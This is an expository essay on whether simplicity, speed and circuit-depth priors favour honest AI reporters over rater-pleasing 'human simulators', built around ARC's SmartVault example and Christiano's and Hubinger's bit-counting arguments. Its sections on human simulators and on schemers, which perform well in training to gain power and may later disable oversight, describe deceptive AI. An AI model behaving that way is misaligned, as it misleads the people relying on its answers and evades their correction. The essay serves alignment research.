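# Speed, circuit-depth and simplicity priors on honest and rater-pleasing AI policies

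## Two policies that fit the same training data

Developers often use human judgement to train AI systems to answer questions. A network produces an answer, a person marks it right or wrong or picks the better of two, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers so that later answers earn better marks. Two different policies can earn full marks, where a policy is a rule for getting from a question, and any other information the system has, to an answer. The honest policy reports what the model's own picture of the world implies. The rater-pleasing policy works out what the human rater would say or approve and gives that answer. The two policies give the same answers, and so earn the same marks, wherever the raters are right, but they differ on questions that the raters would get wrong.

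Which policy a network learns therefore depends partly on what sort of solution training tends to find. Cotra (2021), in a guest post on the blog Cold Takes, described deep learning as a search for a computer program that does a task well, in which the searchers learn very little about how the resulting program works. The search may be biased towards some programs over others that do the task equally well. Some researchers have hoped that a bias towards fast programs would favour honesty, since pleasing a rater seems to take an extra step of thinking about the rater. Others have worried that a bias towards programs with short descriptions would favour rater-pleasing policies.

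### The diamond and the camera

The standard illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. The owners can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machinery, so an AI does. The AI contains a network that takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI carries out the sequence that this model scores highest.

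Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. The owners can judge only the footage, and a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, can look as good as one that stops a thief. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. This is partly because a clever enough plan may get around any fixed set of sensors, and partly because they dislike a world in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

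Yet the network must have the information the owners lack, because it has to take the tampering into account to predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. So the owners might ask, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Here is how the two policies would answer in three cases. The photograph over the lens comes from a lay retelling, Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022).

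| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest policy | Rater-pleasing policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The thief gives up and leaves | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, then takes the diamond | A diamond | No | Yes |

The owners can write reliable training labels only for cases like the first two. ARC's baseline proposal is to let a weak AI run the vault for a while, so that people can understand everything that happens, and to train on their answers to questions about those episodes. The hope is that a network that answers these easy questions correctly will also answer correctly in the third case. It might, but the rater-pleasing policy also answers all the easy questions correctly.

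### Predictor and reporter

ARC calls the network that models the world the predictor. A smaller part, the reporter, answers questions from the predictor's internal state, and only the reporter learns from the human labels. The honest policy is a reporter called the direct translator, and the rater-pleasing policy is a reporter called the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues make the two policies concrete by supposing that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities that change as some of the variables become known. The human also reasons with a Bayes net, but over different variables. The predictor might have one variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct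 translator uses the predictor's variables to find where the diamond is, and sets the human variable to match. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, then runs the human's reasoning on them to get what a person would conclude from the video.

Christiano put the same contrast into symbols in a companion post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021). Let *q* be a question and *ω* the observations, here the footage. Let *s* be a course of events described in human terms, *P* the human's probabilities over such courses, and *O*(*s*) the footage that *s* would produce. The same letters with a prime stand for the AI's versions, and *c* is a map that translates the AI's description of events into the human's. Then:

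HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*))

IntendedAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = *ω*)))

The first formula is the human simulator and the second is the direct translator. In Christiano's example, one world has a cat in the room, and in another somebody has hacked the camera to show a video of a cat. The AI's model represents the two worlds differently, and the map *c* preserves the difference. HumanAnswer is computed from the footage, which is the same in both worlds, so it reports a cat both times. When ARC announced its report, it named learning this kind of map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

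A chatbot trained on ratings has no separate reporter. One network first learns to predict text and then, with the same weights, learns to write replies that people rate highly. Training on ratings can therefore change how the network represents the world as well as how it reports on it. Raters also judge tone, length and helpfulness along with truth, so "what the rater would approve" covers much more than "what the rater believes". A network trained on human writing has also already had to model human opinion. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a language model that replies "seven years of bad luck" to a question about breaking a mirror, but might well call that a superstition if asked about it directly. The model has learned how such texts usually continue, and neither answer shows which policy, if either, it follows. According to EleutherAI's page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most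 common way to find out what a model has learned is some version of asking it.

These differences matter for any argument about how much computation a policy needs. In the SmartVault, one can separate the reporter's computation from the predictor's and ask how much each reporter adds. In a chatbot, it is often unclear where the model's picture of the world ends and the answering begins, so a conclusion about reporters is only suggestive for chatbots.

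### Why better data may not break the tie

Christiano and colleagues try the obvious response, which is to collect labels for cases in which the camera misleads. A trusted person operates the vault, invents ways of fooling the observers, and labels the episodes with what really happened. This penalizes a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates a more thorough human, because it can check for every trick a person could have devised, including the operator's. That reporter still fails on a trick that relies on physics no human understands. They then let AI assistants improve the operator's understanding, but a rater-pleaser that reasons with the improved understanding would fit the new labels too. Next, they let the operator adopt whatever model of the world predicts the footage best within the computing budget. That model may have no variable for a diamond or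 a robber, and it is then unclear how the operator could use it to label anything except the footage. They conclude that data alone is not enough, and that training also needs some built-in preference for the translator.

Their method sets a high bar. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" need only describe a possible case in which it fails, however unlikely. A strategy that survives this would be very reassuring, but one that fails might still work on most real networks. The SmartVault example therefore shows that the labels can fail to determine which policy a network learns, but it doesn't estimate how often a real network would become a human simulator.

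### Prior against fit

A learning process's preference among solutions that fit the data equally well is its prior, or inductive bias. When the fit is not quite equal, the prior and the fit trade against each other, and probability theory gives the rate:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the ratio of the two policies' probabilities before any training data. The likelihood ratio is the probability that one policy gives the recorded answers, divided by the probability that the other gives them. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. Base-2 logarithms of these quantities are measured in bits, where one bit is a factor of two.

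In Christiano's made-up example in *A problem and three ideas* (2021), the part of the network that answers honestly takes 10,000 bits to specify, and the part that predicts the human's answer takes 1,000. A prior that halves a policy's probability for each extra bit of description then favours the rater-pleaser by 9,000 bits, or odds of 2 to the power 9,000. Suppose that on some training questions the recorded answer is one that the honest policy gives with near certainty and the rater-pleaser gives with a probability of about one in a thousand. Each such answer favours the honest policy by about 10 bits, so about 900 of them cancel the rater-pleaser's advantage.

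The same arithmetic can also work against honesty. Suppose some adjustment gives the honest policy a prior advantage of 9,000 bits, and the raters sometimes make mistakes that a good model of them would predict. If each mistake favors the rater-pleasing policy by 10 bits, 900 mistakes cancel that advantage, which is an error rate of 0.09 percent in a set of a million labels. If the rater-pleasing policy instead gains an average of only a hundredth of a bit per answer, it needs 900,000 answers. Because the prior advantage is fixed while the likelihood advantage grows with the data, Christiano warns that even a slightly better fit determines which policy is favored once the dataset is large enough.

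If a policy must match every label exactly, a single wrong label rules out the honest policy. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a list of answers with one wrong label, which no longer fits the rule "tell the truth" but still fits the rule "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth".

This is why the question about priors is simplest when the labels contain no errors. Both policies then fit the recorded answers equally well, so the likelihood ratio is one and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume error-free labels, and they do not think the assumption hopeless in practice. Training could penalise an answer only when a person judges it unambiguously worse than an alternative, an AI critic could point out ways in which the person may have slipped, and people could recheck the few examples with an outsized influence on the reporter. Developers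 who knew the size of the prior advantage would also know how many mistakes they could tolerate. Others think the errors are the main problem. The report cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who expects that for a powerful enough AI the best predictor of the labels will always model the person who produced them. The odds formula is compatible with both views, since a favourable prior helps if predictable errors stay few as the data grow, but only delays the rater-pleasing policy's eventual advantage if they keep occurring at a steady rate.

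Developers can try to create a prior as well as study the one they have. They can add a penalty, called a regularizer, to the training loss, so that training minimises the sum of the network's errors and, for example, the amount of computation it uses. In a probabilistic reading, the loss corresponds to the negative log likelihood and the penalty to the negative log prior. Weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero, corresponds to a bell-curve prior over the parameters. With perfect labels and a penalty on the reporter, training selects the reporter with the smaller penalty, and which one that is depends on what the penalty measures. The odds formula assumes a learner that weighs all the candidates at once. Real networks are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step from a starting point, so its "prior" is an approximation of uncertain accuracy.

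### Pleasing raters by calculation, by habit and by design

An AI can tell raters what they want to hear in more than one way. The human simulator does it by modeling the rater afresh for each answer. If somebody asks whether a broken mirror brings bad luck, it works out what the rater believes about broken mirrors and gives that belief as its answer.

A network could earn the same scores with stored habits. During training it may have picked up a tendency to flatter, or to dismiss folk sayings, because such replies scored well, and it can apply that tendency without modelling a rater. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical chatbot trained only on questions about superstitions. Asked what happens when you stick a fork in an electrical socket, it replies that nothing happens and that anyone who says otherwise is superstitious. A system that modelled the rater would not make that mistake.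 A habit can also take less computation than simulating the rater, which has to be done again for every question.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "schemer", a term he credits to Cotra, for an AI that understands how its developers are training it and performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. The definition specifies why the AI behaves well but not how it arrives at its answers. A schemer might model its raters closely, or it might answer thousands of questions honestly because honesty scores well, and lie on the one occasion when lying would help it gain power. A human simulator need not have any plans. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed, situationally aware, somewhat better than human AI produced by ordinary training methods, and he calls the figure a rough stab.

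Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, distinguish motives in a similar way. "Fitness-seekers" pursue reward, or something close to it, for its own sake, schemers pursue it as a means, and "kludges" are collections of narrower drives that happen to produce high reward together. These types match the classification by method only loosely, since a fitness-seeker may or may not think about a rater, but kludges are close to stored habits. All three can behave identically in training and then, as Mallen stresses in a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, very differently in use. The schemer may try to disable oversight once it has the chance, while a kludge tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue any unprecedented strategy competently.

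Whether training produces general motives or a set of narrow habits probably depends on how varied it is. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a network that keeps encountering new kinds of task, for which it has no ready habit, will come to rely on more general motives. If developers use only a few reward schemes, a few habits may be enough. They also note that current models keep much of the character they acquired from predicting human text, and that many finish training without finding the tricks that would have earned more reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the misalignment of current systems as still somewhat incoherent, though increasingly like fitness-seeking.

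## Four measures of what a policy costs

The odds formula requires a cost for each policy. Researchers mainly measure this cost by the length of the policy's description, its running time, the number of gates in a circuit that computes it, or the longest chain of gates in that circuit. These measures can rank the same two policies in opposite orders, even on a small task.

A policy receives a ring of 20 bits and must output the result of applying a fixed rule to them 1,000 times. In each round, every bit takes the value *left* XOR (*itself* OR *right*), where *left* and *right* are its neighbours. We assume that nobody knows a shortcut. One policy runs the rule round by round. Another stores the final state for each of the 1,048,576 possible starting states and looks up the answer. They agree on every input, so they fit any training data equally well.

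### Description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed universal machine, one that can run any program. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) contrasts it with Shannon's information theory, in which the information in a message depends on the probability distribution it came from. Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a single string, without a distribution. For a policy, the corresponding quantity is the length of the shortest program that turns each question into the policy's answer.

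The length of a policy's shortest program depends on the universal machine, but only up to a constant. A universal machine can run another machine's programs after reading a description of that machine, so its shortest programs are longer than the other machine's by at most the length of that description.

The round-by-round program has to contain the rule, a counter and a loop, which might take 500 bits in a compact language. The lookup table, written out in full, has 1,048,576 entries of 20 bits each, or about 21 million bits. A short program could instead generate the table by running the rule on every starting state, but it would need about a billion rounds before it gave its first answer. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't include that delay. It depends only on the answers, which are the same for both policies, so it is about 500 bits for each. A prior can distinguish the two methods only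 if it scores each program as written.

The Solomonoff prior turns lengths into probabilities. Feed a universal machine with fair coin tosses in place of a program. The tosses spell out a particular program *p*, of length *l*(*p*), with probability 2^(−*l*(*p*)). The probability that the machine prints something beginning with the string *x* is then

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−*l*(*p*)), summed over the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

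The sum counts each program only up to the last bit the machine reads, so no program is the beginning of another. The Kraft inequality then implies that the programs' weights add up to at most 1. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the odds against the written-out table are about 2 to the power 21 million.

Such a prior predicts well. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) considers any predictor that averages over a list of candidates, with starting weights that sum to at most 1. On every sequence, its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of a candidate with starting weight *w* by at most −log *w*. If the right candidate starts with weight 2^(−500), the predictor's total loss is at most 500 bits higher than that candidate's, however long the sequence.

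Kolmogorov complexity sets no limit on how long a program may run, and its drawback is that no algorithm can compute it for every string. Sterkenburg traces the underlying conflict to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computable method can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any computable method, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never learns to predict it.

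### Running time

The running time *t*(*p*, *x*) is the number of steps that program *p* takes on input *x*. It varies with the input, so writers use either its average over a distribution of inputs or its worst case.

In the example, the round-by-round program does two logical operations on each of 20 bits in each of 1,000 rounds, or 40,000 operations. If the machine can jump to any memory address in one step, the lookup policy needs only about 40 operations to read the 20-bit address and copy out the 20-bit answer, so counting operations reverses the ranking by description length.

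Neither policy runs faster on some inputs than on others, but a third policy could. Suppose that ten starting states make up 90 percent of the questions. A program could store those ten answers in 400 bits, 20 for each state and 20 for each answer, and run the rule only on the other questions. Its average would fall to about 100 rounds, while its worst case would stay at 1,000. The post *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* summarises an argument by Paul Colognese that a worst-case limit leaves spare time on easy inputs, which a policy could use for thoughts its developers would not want, whereas an average counts every step.

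Running time alone cannot serve as a prior over programs. Appending unused code to a program that prints 1 and stops gives infinitely many longer programs that take the same time to run. If weight depended only on time, they would all have the same weight, and infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to 1. A length term solves the problem by making the weights shrink as programs grow. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made this point about Turing machines in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), and added that circuit size needs no such term.

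### Circuit size and circuit depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to an output. Each circuit takes inputs of one fixed length, and every gate runs on every input, so the circuit does the same amount of computation on average as in the worst case.

In the example, each bit needs one OR gate and one XOR gate per round, so a round takes 40 gates with a depth of two. The circuit cannot loop, so it needs a separate copy of the rule for each round, for a total of 40,000 gates and a depth of 2,000.

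A circuit can look up an answer in a table using selectors, which are small groups of gates that pass on one of two values, depending on a third. The first bit of the starting state picks one half of the table, the second bit picks half of that, and after 20 levels one entry remains. Each selector has three gates and a depth of two. The whole structure has about 21 million selectors and 63 million gates, but a depth of only about 40.

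| Measure | Round-by-round program | Lookup table | Cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description length | About 500 bits | About 21 million bits | Program |
| Running time, with one-step memory access | About 40,000 operations | About 40 operations | Lookup table |
| Circuit size | 40,000 gates | About 63 million gates | Program |
| Circuit depth | 2,000 gates | About 40 gates | Lookup table |

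Circuit size agrees with description length here because a small circuit always has a fairly short description. Writing a circuit down means listing each gate's type and the two wires that feed it. For the 40,000-gate circuit, this takes 4 bits per type and 16 bits per wire, or 1.44 million bits in total. So a small circuit cannot hold a large, patternless table: with fewer than about half a million gates, there are too few different circuits to cover all the tables of 21 million bits. Circuit size can also serve as a prior on its own, because there are only finitely many circuits of each size and a fixed share of the probability can go to each size.

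But circuit size also increases with running time. The program's 500 bits became 40,000 gates only because the circuit has to repeat the full rule for each round. With two million rounds, the copies would take 80 million gates, and the lookup table would have the advantage in size too.

Depth doesn't measure parallel work. Doubling the number of entries in the table doubles the gates but adds only one level of selectors. A policy that does two jobs in parallel is only as deep as the deeper one, so thinking about the rater alongside the question could add no depth. Depth also doesn't distinguish a pattern from noise, since any function of 20 bits, however random, has a lookup table about 40 gates deep.

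This is why Hubinger warned that a strong enough penalty on depth or time selects a table of memorised answers, which is useless for questions outside the table. A commenter on his post objected that this does not hold for every task in the circuit model. If the task is to return the last bit of the input, a single wire is enough, while the depth of a table grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. Hubinger answered that realistic tasks are harder than that, which seems right for answering questions about the world.

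### Levin's complexity and the Speed Prior

Leonid Levin's measure, written *Kt*, combines length and time in one number:

*Kt*(*x*) = the minimum, over programs *p* that print *x*, of *l*(*p*) + log₂ *t*(*p*, *x*).

This measure adds one bit to the description length for each doubling of the running time. In the example, the round-by-round program totals about 500 + 15 bits, since log₂ 40,000 is about 15, and the lookup table totals about 21 million bits. The table is a thousand times faster, but that saves only about 10 bits. It would have the lower total only if the program took more than about 2 to the power 21 million steps.

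The formula comes from a search procedure. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) describes a version called FAST. In phase *i*, FAST runs every program of length *l* ≤ *i* for 2^(*i* − *l*) steps, so in phase 10 a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets two. A program finishes in phase *i* exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most *i*. The *Kt* of a string, rounded up, is therefore the number of the phase in which FAST first prints the string.

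Schmidhuber wanted a prior in which the total probability of everything that takes more than *t* steps to compute, by the most efficient method, is inversely proportional to *t*. Each phase of FAST takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so he gave each phase half the weight of the previous one. The result is the Speed Prior, which he published under that name in *The Speed Prior* (2002):

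*S*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−*i*) *Sᵢ*(*x*), summed over the phases *i* = 1, 2, 3, …

where *Sᵢ*(*x*) is the sum of 2^(−*l*(*p*)) over the programs *p* that print *x* in phase *i*.

One can also sample from it by tossing a coin until it lands heads, then running a universal machine with a budget of 2^*i* steps, where *i* is the number of tosses. Each time the machine needs another bit of its program, one tosses the coin to supply the bit and halves the budget.

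Under this procedure a program's length lowers its weight twice, because the tosses have to produce every bit of the program and because each bit halves the time left to run it. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that, up to a constant factor, a program's weight in the Speed Prior is 2^(−2*l*(*p*)) / *t*(*p*, *x*). Each extra bit of program divides the weight by four, compared with two in the Solomonoff prior, and doubling the running time halves it. In the example, the Speed Prior favours the round-by-round program over the lookup table by about 42 million bits.

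Filan and colleagues proposed a variant that penalises length only once. The weight is 2^(−*l*(*p*)) / *t*(*p*, *x*), which is 2 to the power of minus the quantity that *Kt* minimises. They proved that it shares two properties with Schmidhuber's prior. First, the strings that no program can print within *t* steps have a total probability of at most 1/*t*. Second, if some program prints a sequence at a certain speed, the share of the weight held by much slower programs shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows.

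They also proved the first general bounds on how well such priors predict. If a program can generate the sequence in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length, then the number of mistakes with either prior grows only with the logarithm of the length. For random sequences whose probabilities can be estimated efficiently, the variant's extra loss over *n* steps, compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities, is at most of order √(*n* log *n*). Whether Schmidhuber's prior does as well on random sequences is an open question, but Filan and colleagues suspect that it doesn't. A program that prints random data must contain about one bit for each bit of randomness, and his prior penalizes each of those bits twice.

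Both priors are computable, unlike the Solomonoff prior, but they take too long to compute in practice. Schmidhuber's takes exponential time in the length of the string, and the variant takes doubly exponential time. Filan and colleagues used a version of Putnam's trick to show that neither can be approximated in polynomial time. Given such an approximation, one could build, also in polynomial time, a sequence in which every term is the opposite of what the approximation predicts. The bound on mistakes would then guarantee few errors on a sequence that causes an error every time, which is a contradiction. Polynomial time is enough for Schmidhuber's prior on sequences that are themselves easy to compute.

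According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), roughly, the probabilities of time-bounded universal distributions can be computed efficiently only if one-way functions do not exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes that they exist. Anyone who wants to train a network under a prior like these distributions will have to use a cruder penalty instead.

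The theorems about prediction also do not establish which of two equally accurate policies a speed prior favors, such as a direct translator or a human simulator.

### One name for a family of priors

Writers on AI alignment use "speed prior" more loosely than Schmidhuber did. Hubinger uses it for a class of priors that includes mixtures of circuit size and depth, as well as mixtures of description length with average or worst-case running time on a Turing machine. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* adopts his usage and lists quantities that a developer might penalize in the training loss, such as the total size of a network that grows during training, the average number of activations per task, or an estimate of the network's depth as a circuit.

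A reader of that post objected that its opening was confusing because the name already belonged to Schmidhuber's definition, which is older than the field of AI alignment. The reader suggested "a speed prior" or "speed priors" for the general idea. Hubinger agreed that "a speed prior" is probably better, though he said he usually imagines Schmidhuber's by default. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* objected separately that it is nonstandard to call circuit size a speed prior rather than a simplicity prior, and that intuitions about programs do not carry over to circuits.

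The objections matter because the two definitions can favour different programs. In the example, Schmidhuber's prior favours the round-by-round program by a huge margin, while a prior on circuit depth favours the lookup table. Showing that "the speed prior" favours honesty under one definition therefore doesn't show that it does under the other.

### Fastest on which machine?

Even with one measure fixed, the fastest program depends on the machine that runs it. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* uses an example from Michael Sipser's textbook on the theory of computation, in which the task is to check that a string consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. A one-tape Turing machine, which has a single strip of cells and a head that moves one cell at a time, first checks that no 0 follows a 1. It then sweeps the tape repeatedly, each time checking that the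 total number of 0s and 1s left is even and then crossing off every other 0 and every other 1. With 13 zeros, the number left runs 13, 6, 3, 1, and the pattern odd, even, odd, odd gives the binary digits of 13 from last to first. The machine is in effect comparing the number of 0s with the number of 1s in binary, digit by digit. For a string of length *N*, it needs about log *N* sweeps of about *N* steps each.

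A two-tape machine copies the 0s onto its second tape, then crosses one off for each 1 it reads, and finishes in about *N* steps. Both methods are the best possible on their own machines, up to constant factors. For a string of a million symbols, log₂ *N* is about 20, so the gap is substantial.

Complexity theorists mostly tolerate such gaps. They assume that any reasonable machine can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, and a Turing machine that takes *t* steps can be converted into a circuit with at most on the order of *t*² gates. These bounds are precise enough to decide whether a problem is tractable, but not to choose between two policies when the amount of computation they need differs by a factor of two.

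The comparison also needs a fixed set of inputs. A program that takes 100*n* steps on inputs of length *n* is slower than one that takes *n*² steps when *n* is below 100 and faster when *n* is above 100, so neither is faster on all inputs.

The lookup table's running time depends heavily on the choice of machine. The count of 40 operations assumed that the machine could jump to any address in one step. If the table is on a Turing machine's tape, the head has to move past about ten million cells to reach an average entry, and the round-by-round program, which only moves back and forth over its 20 bits, is much faster. The machines that Filan and colleagues use read their programs one bit at a time, so a run takes at least as many steps as the number of program bits read. But a Turing machine could also store the whole table in its internal states and read off the answer almost as fast as it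 reads the input, because a step counts as one step however many states there are.

A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that signals take time to cross space, so the time to reach one item among *n* grows at least as fast as the cube root of *n*, or the square root if heat limits how densely gates can be packed. For 21 million bits, the cube root is about 276 and the square root about 4,600. If one unit of this time equals one gate delay, the lookup table is faster than the 2,000-gate chain under the cube-root limit and slower under the square-root limit.

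## Whether the simplest policy is honest

Telling the truth sounds like a simpler rule than working out what a rater would say and repeating it. Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) sets out a training plan that depends on this intuition. The plan resembles ARC's baseline proposal, in which people label only the easy questions. Christiano also argued in 2021 that a preference for short descriptions could favour the rater-pleasing policy instead.

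### A pointer or a dictionary

Suppose an AI has watched several days of video and must say whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People later check what happened and record the answer for training. The honest and rater-pleasing policies need the same world model to forecast Alice's evening, and differ only in how they turn that forecast into an answer.

The honest policy needs something like a dictionary that connects words such as "train" and "home" to variables in the AI's world model. This dictionary is long because word meanings contain a lot of detail that no short rule captures. But a good world model can already predict what the people who write the training answers will write, so the rater-pleasing policy needs only a short instruction to look up that prediction.

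In Christiano's made-up example, this dictionary takes 10,000 bits and this pointer takes 1,000. The world model takes another *N* bits, where *N* is about a trillion, so the honest policy takes *N* + 10,000 bits and the rater-pleasing policy takes *N* + 1,000. The gap is less than a hundred-millionth of either total, but *N* cancels in the comparison, so the rater-pleasing policy keeps its full 9,000-bit advantage. The argument requires only that the dictionary be longer than the pointer.

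It may not be longer if the world model also makes the dictionary cheaper. Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, analyses an AI that has a world model *W*, draws logical conclusions from it, and turns those conclusions into an answer. The honest final step, *f*₊, translates the question into the AI's internal language and translates the result back. The rater-pleasing final step, *f*₋, searches the conclusions for a statement of the form "the human answers *a* to question *q*" and outputs *a*. It can treat the question as a string of characters without understanding it. The other parts of the two policies are the same, so a simplicity prior puts honesty at no disadvantage only if

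*K*(*f*₊ | *W*) ≤ *K*(*f*₋ | *W*),

where *K*(*f* | *W*) is the number of bits it takes to specify *f* given *W*.

Hubinger thinks it very plausible that a world model containing humans has enough information about language to close the gap, but describes two cases in which it would not. The model might represent people as neurons, in which case it could predict their speech without containing anything that *f*₊ could easily reuse as a dictionary. Or it might represent how people reason in words, including their mistakes and biases. The simplest way to build *f*₊ is then to copy that representation, mistakes included, so the supposedly honest policy gives the same answers as the rater-pleasing one.

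### When the rater-pleaser must build its own human

ARC's report on the SmartVault starts from the opposite intuition. One strategy it considers is to penalise the reporter's complexity, for example through weight decay or early stopping. The human simulator has to specify everything the human believes about how the world works. The direct translator has to specify only how each human concept appears in the predictor's variables, not how the concepts relate to one another.

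Narrower questions increase the translator's advantage. If the questions are only about where the diamond is, the translator needs to translate only a few concepts. The human simulator still needs most of the human's model, since anything a person knows about thieves, cameras or fakes may affect what they conclude about the diamond.

Their counterexample is a very large predictor. The length of the human simulator's description depends on the human's model, which stays the same when the developers build a bigger predictor, but the translator's description may grow with the predictor, without any obvious limit. For example, if the question is how many people are in the room, a predictor that represents rigid bodies is fairly easy to translate. If the predictor represents molecules, atoms or fields, the translator needs a longer and longer account of which arrangements count as a person. Christiano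 and colleagues say this example is not particularly realistic, and that the growth could not continue forever because the physical world has finite complexity. They add that the inner workings of existing networks already look complex enough to make translation complicated.

They also work through a more exact case in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules about their neighbours. The predictor has the rules and tracks every cell. The humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and from these counts they infer objects, such as one that has five cells and moves diagonally. To answer questions about an object, the translator needs its exact cell pattern, and describing that pattern takes bits in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only a description of how objects behave, which gets little longer as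 the objects get bigger. A patternless object that fills a 100-by-100 square could take 10,000 bits to write down, while "moves diagonally at speed 1" would be as short as before. So the human simulator becomes the simpler reporter once the objects are large enough.

The two arguments differ on whether the rater-pleasing policy can reuse the predictor's model of people. Christiano's pointer argument assumes that it can, so pleasing the rater adds little complexity however complicated people are. The complexity penalty assumes that it can't, so the policy must include a whole human model, which counts towards its complexity. If either assumption could be true, the penalty favours honesty only when the rater-pleasing policy can't reuse the predictor's model of people and the predictor's concepts are close enough to human ones for the translation to be short.

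Christiano and colleagues think the reporter will almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of humans if the two are trained together. They focus instead on a reporter that builds its own model of a human, because a developer who prevented reuse could still end up with such a reporter, which might be simpler than the translator. This problem is also more general, since it arises even when the predictor has no reason to model people.

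### Making the dictionary pay for itself

Christiano proposed a remedy for the case with reuse. An honest policy contains two descriptions of language, one in its dictionary and one in its model of how people talk. If training specified language first and then used that description to help specify the people, the second description would add less complexity.

The network in this method has one world model and two small heads that turn its results into answers. One head answers honestly and the other predicts the human's answer. Christiano imagines choosing the network's parameters at random in two stages. The first stage specifies both heads and half of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest, including how people answer questions, and repeats until the two heads agree on a set of reliable training questions.

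Rejecting candidates makes each survivor more probable. If a fraction *r* of the random second stages pass, each one that passes becomes 1/*r* times as likely as it was, which is a saving of log₂(1/*r*) bits. In Christiano's example, the first stage costs *N*/2 + 11,000 bits, for half the world model, the 10,000-bit honest head and the 1,000-bit predicting head. The second stage would ordinarily cost *N*/2. But a random model of people is very unlikely to use language correctly. If it is as unlikely to do so as a random dictionary, the fraction that passes is 2 to the power −10,000, and the saving is 10,000 bits. The total is

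(*N*/2 + 11,000) + (*N*/2 − 10,000) = *N* + 1,000,

the same as for the simple rater-pleasing policy.

A short program could contain the first stage and an instruction to search for a second stage that makes the heads agree, so a simplicity prior might seem able to find this trick without help. But that program would have to carry out an enormous search every time it ran. Christiano's method moves the search into training, where he hoped a clever algorithm could approximate it.

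The method produces a tie at best, so Christiano adds a second way of labelling to break it. In the simple process, a person who was there answers the question. In the careful process, people combine camera footage, several witnesses and help from AI systems, which catches some of the simple process's mistakes. The answering head must match the careful labels on a large set of questions, including some that the simple process gets wrong. The agreement test uses only a smaller set on which the simple labels are right. Christiano supposes that predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits and predicting the careful one takes 2,000, because the careful process uses AI systems that a network of similar size would struggle to simulate.

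| Head that answers | Other head | Bits for both heads | Bits recovered | Total above *N* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | Predicts simple labels | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest | Predicts careful labels | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Predicts careful labels | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Predicts simple labels | At least 2,000 | Under 1,000, if the two usually agree | More than 1,000 |
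| Predicts simple labels | Any | Fails to fit the large set | | |

In this example, the honest head has the shortest description of the policies that fit, 1,000 bits shorter than that of a network that only predicts careful labels. This margin depends on several assumptions, any of which could fail. For instance, the small set must be rich enough to determine how language is used, and the simple and careful processes must agree often enough that their agreement saves a network few bits.

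### Other uses of the same discount

Hubinger and Christiano looked for policies that would defeat this method. It helps to replace the two heads with one that gives answers and one that reports whether a check has passed. The honest network uses the check to require that a translation agree with a prediction of the human's answer. But a network could use any condition as the check and still reduce its complexity, minus the complexity of describing that condition. A rater-pleasing network can therefore get the same benefit by checking something else.

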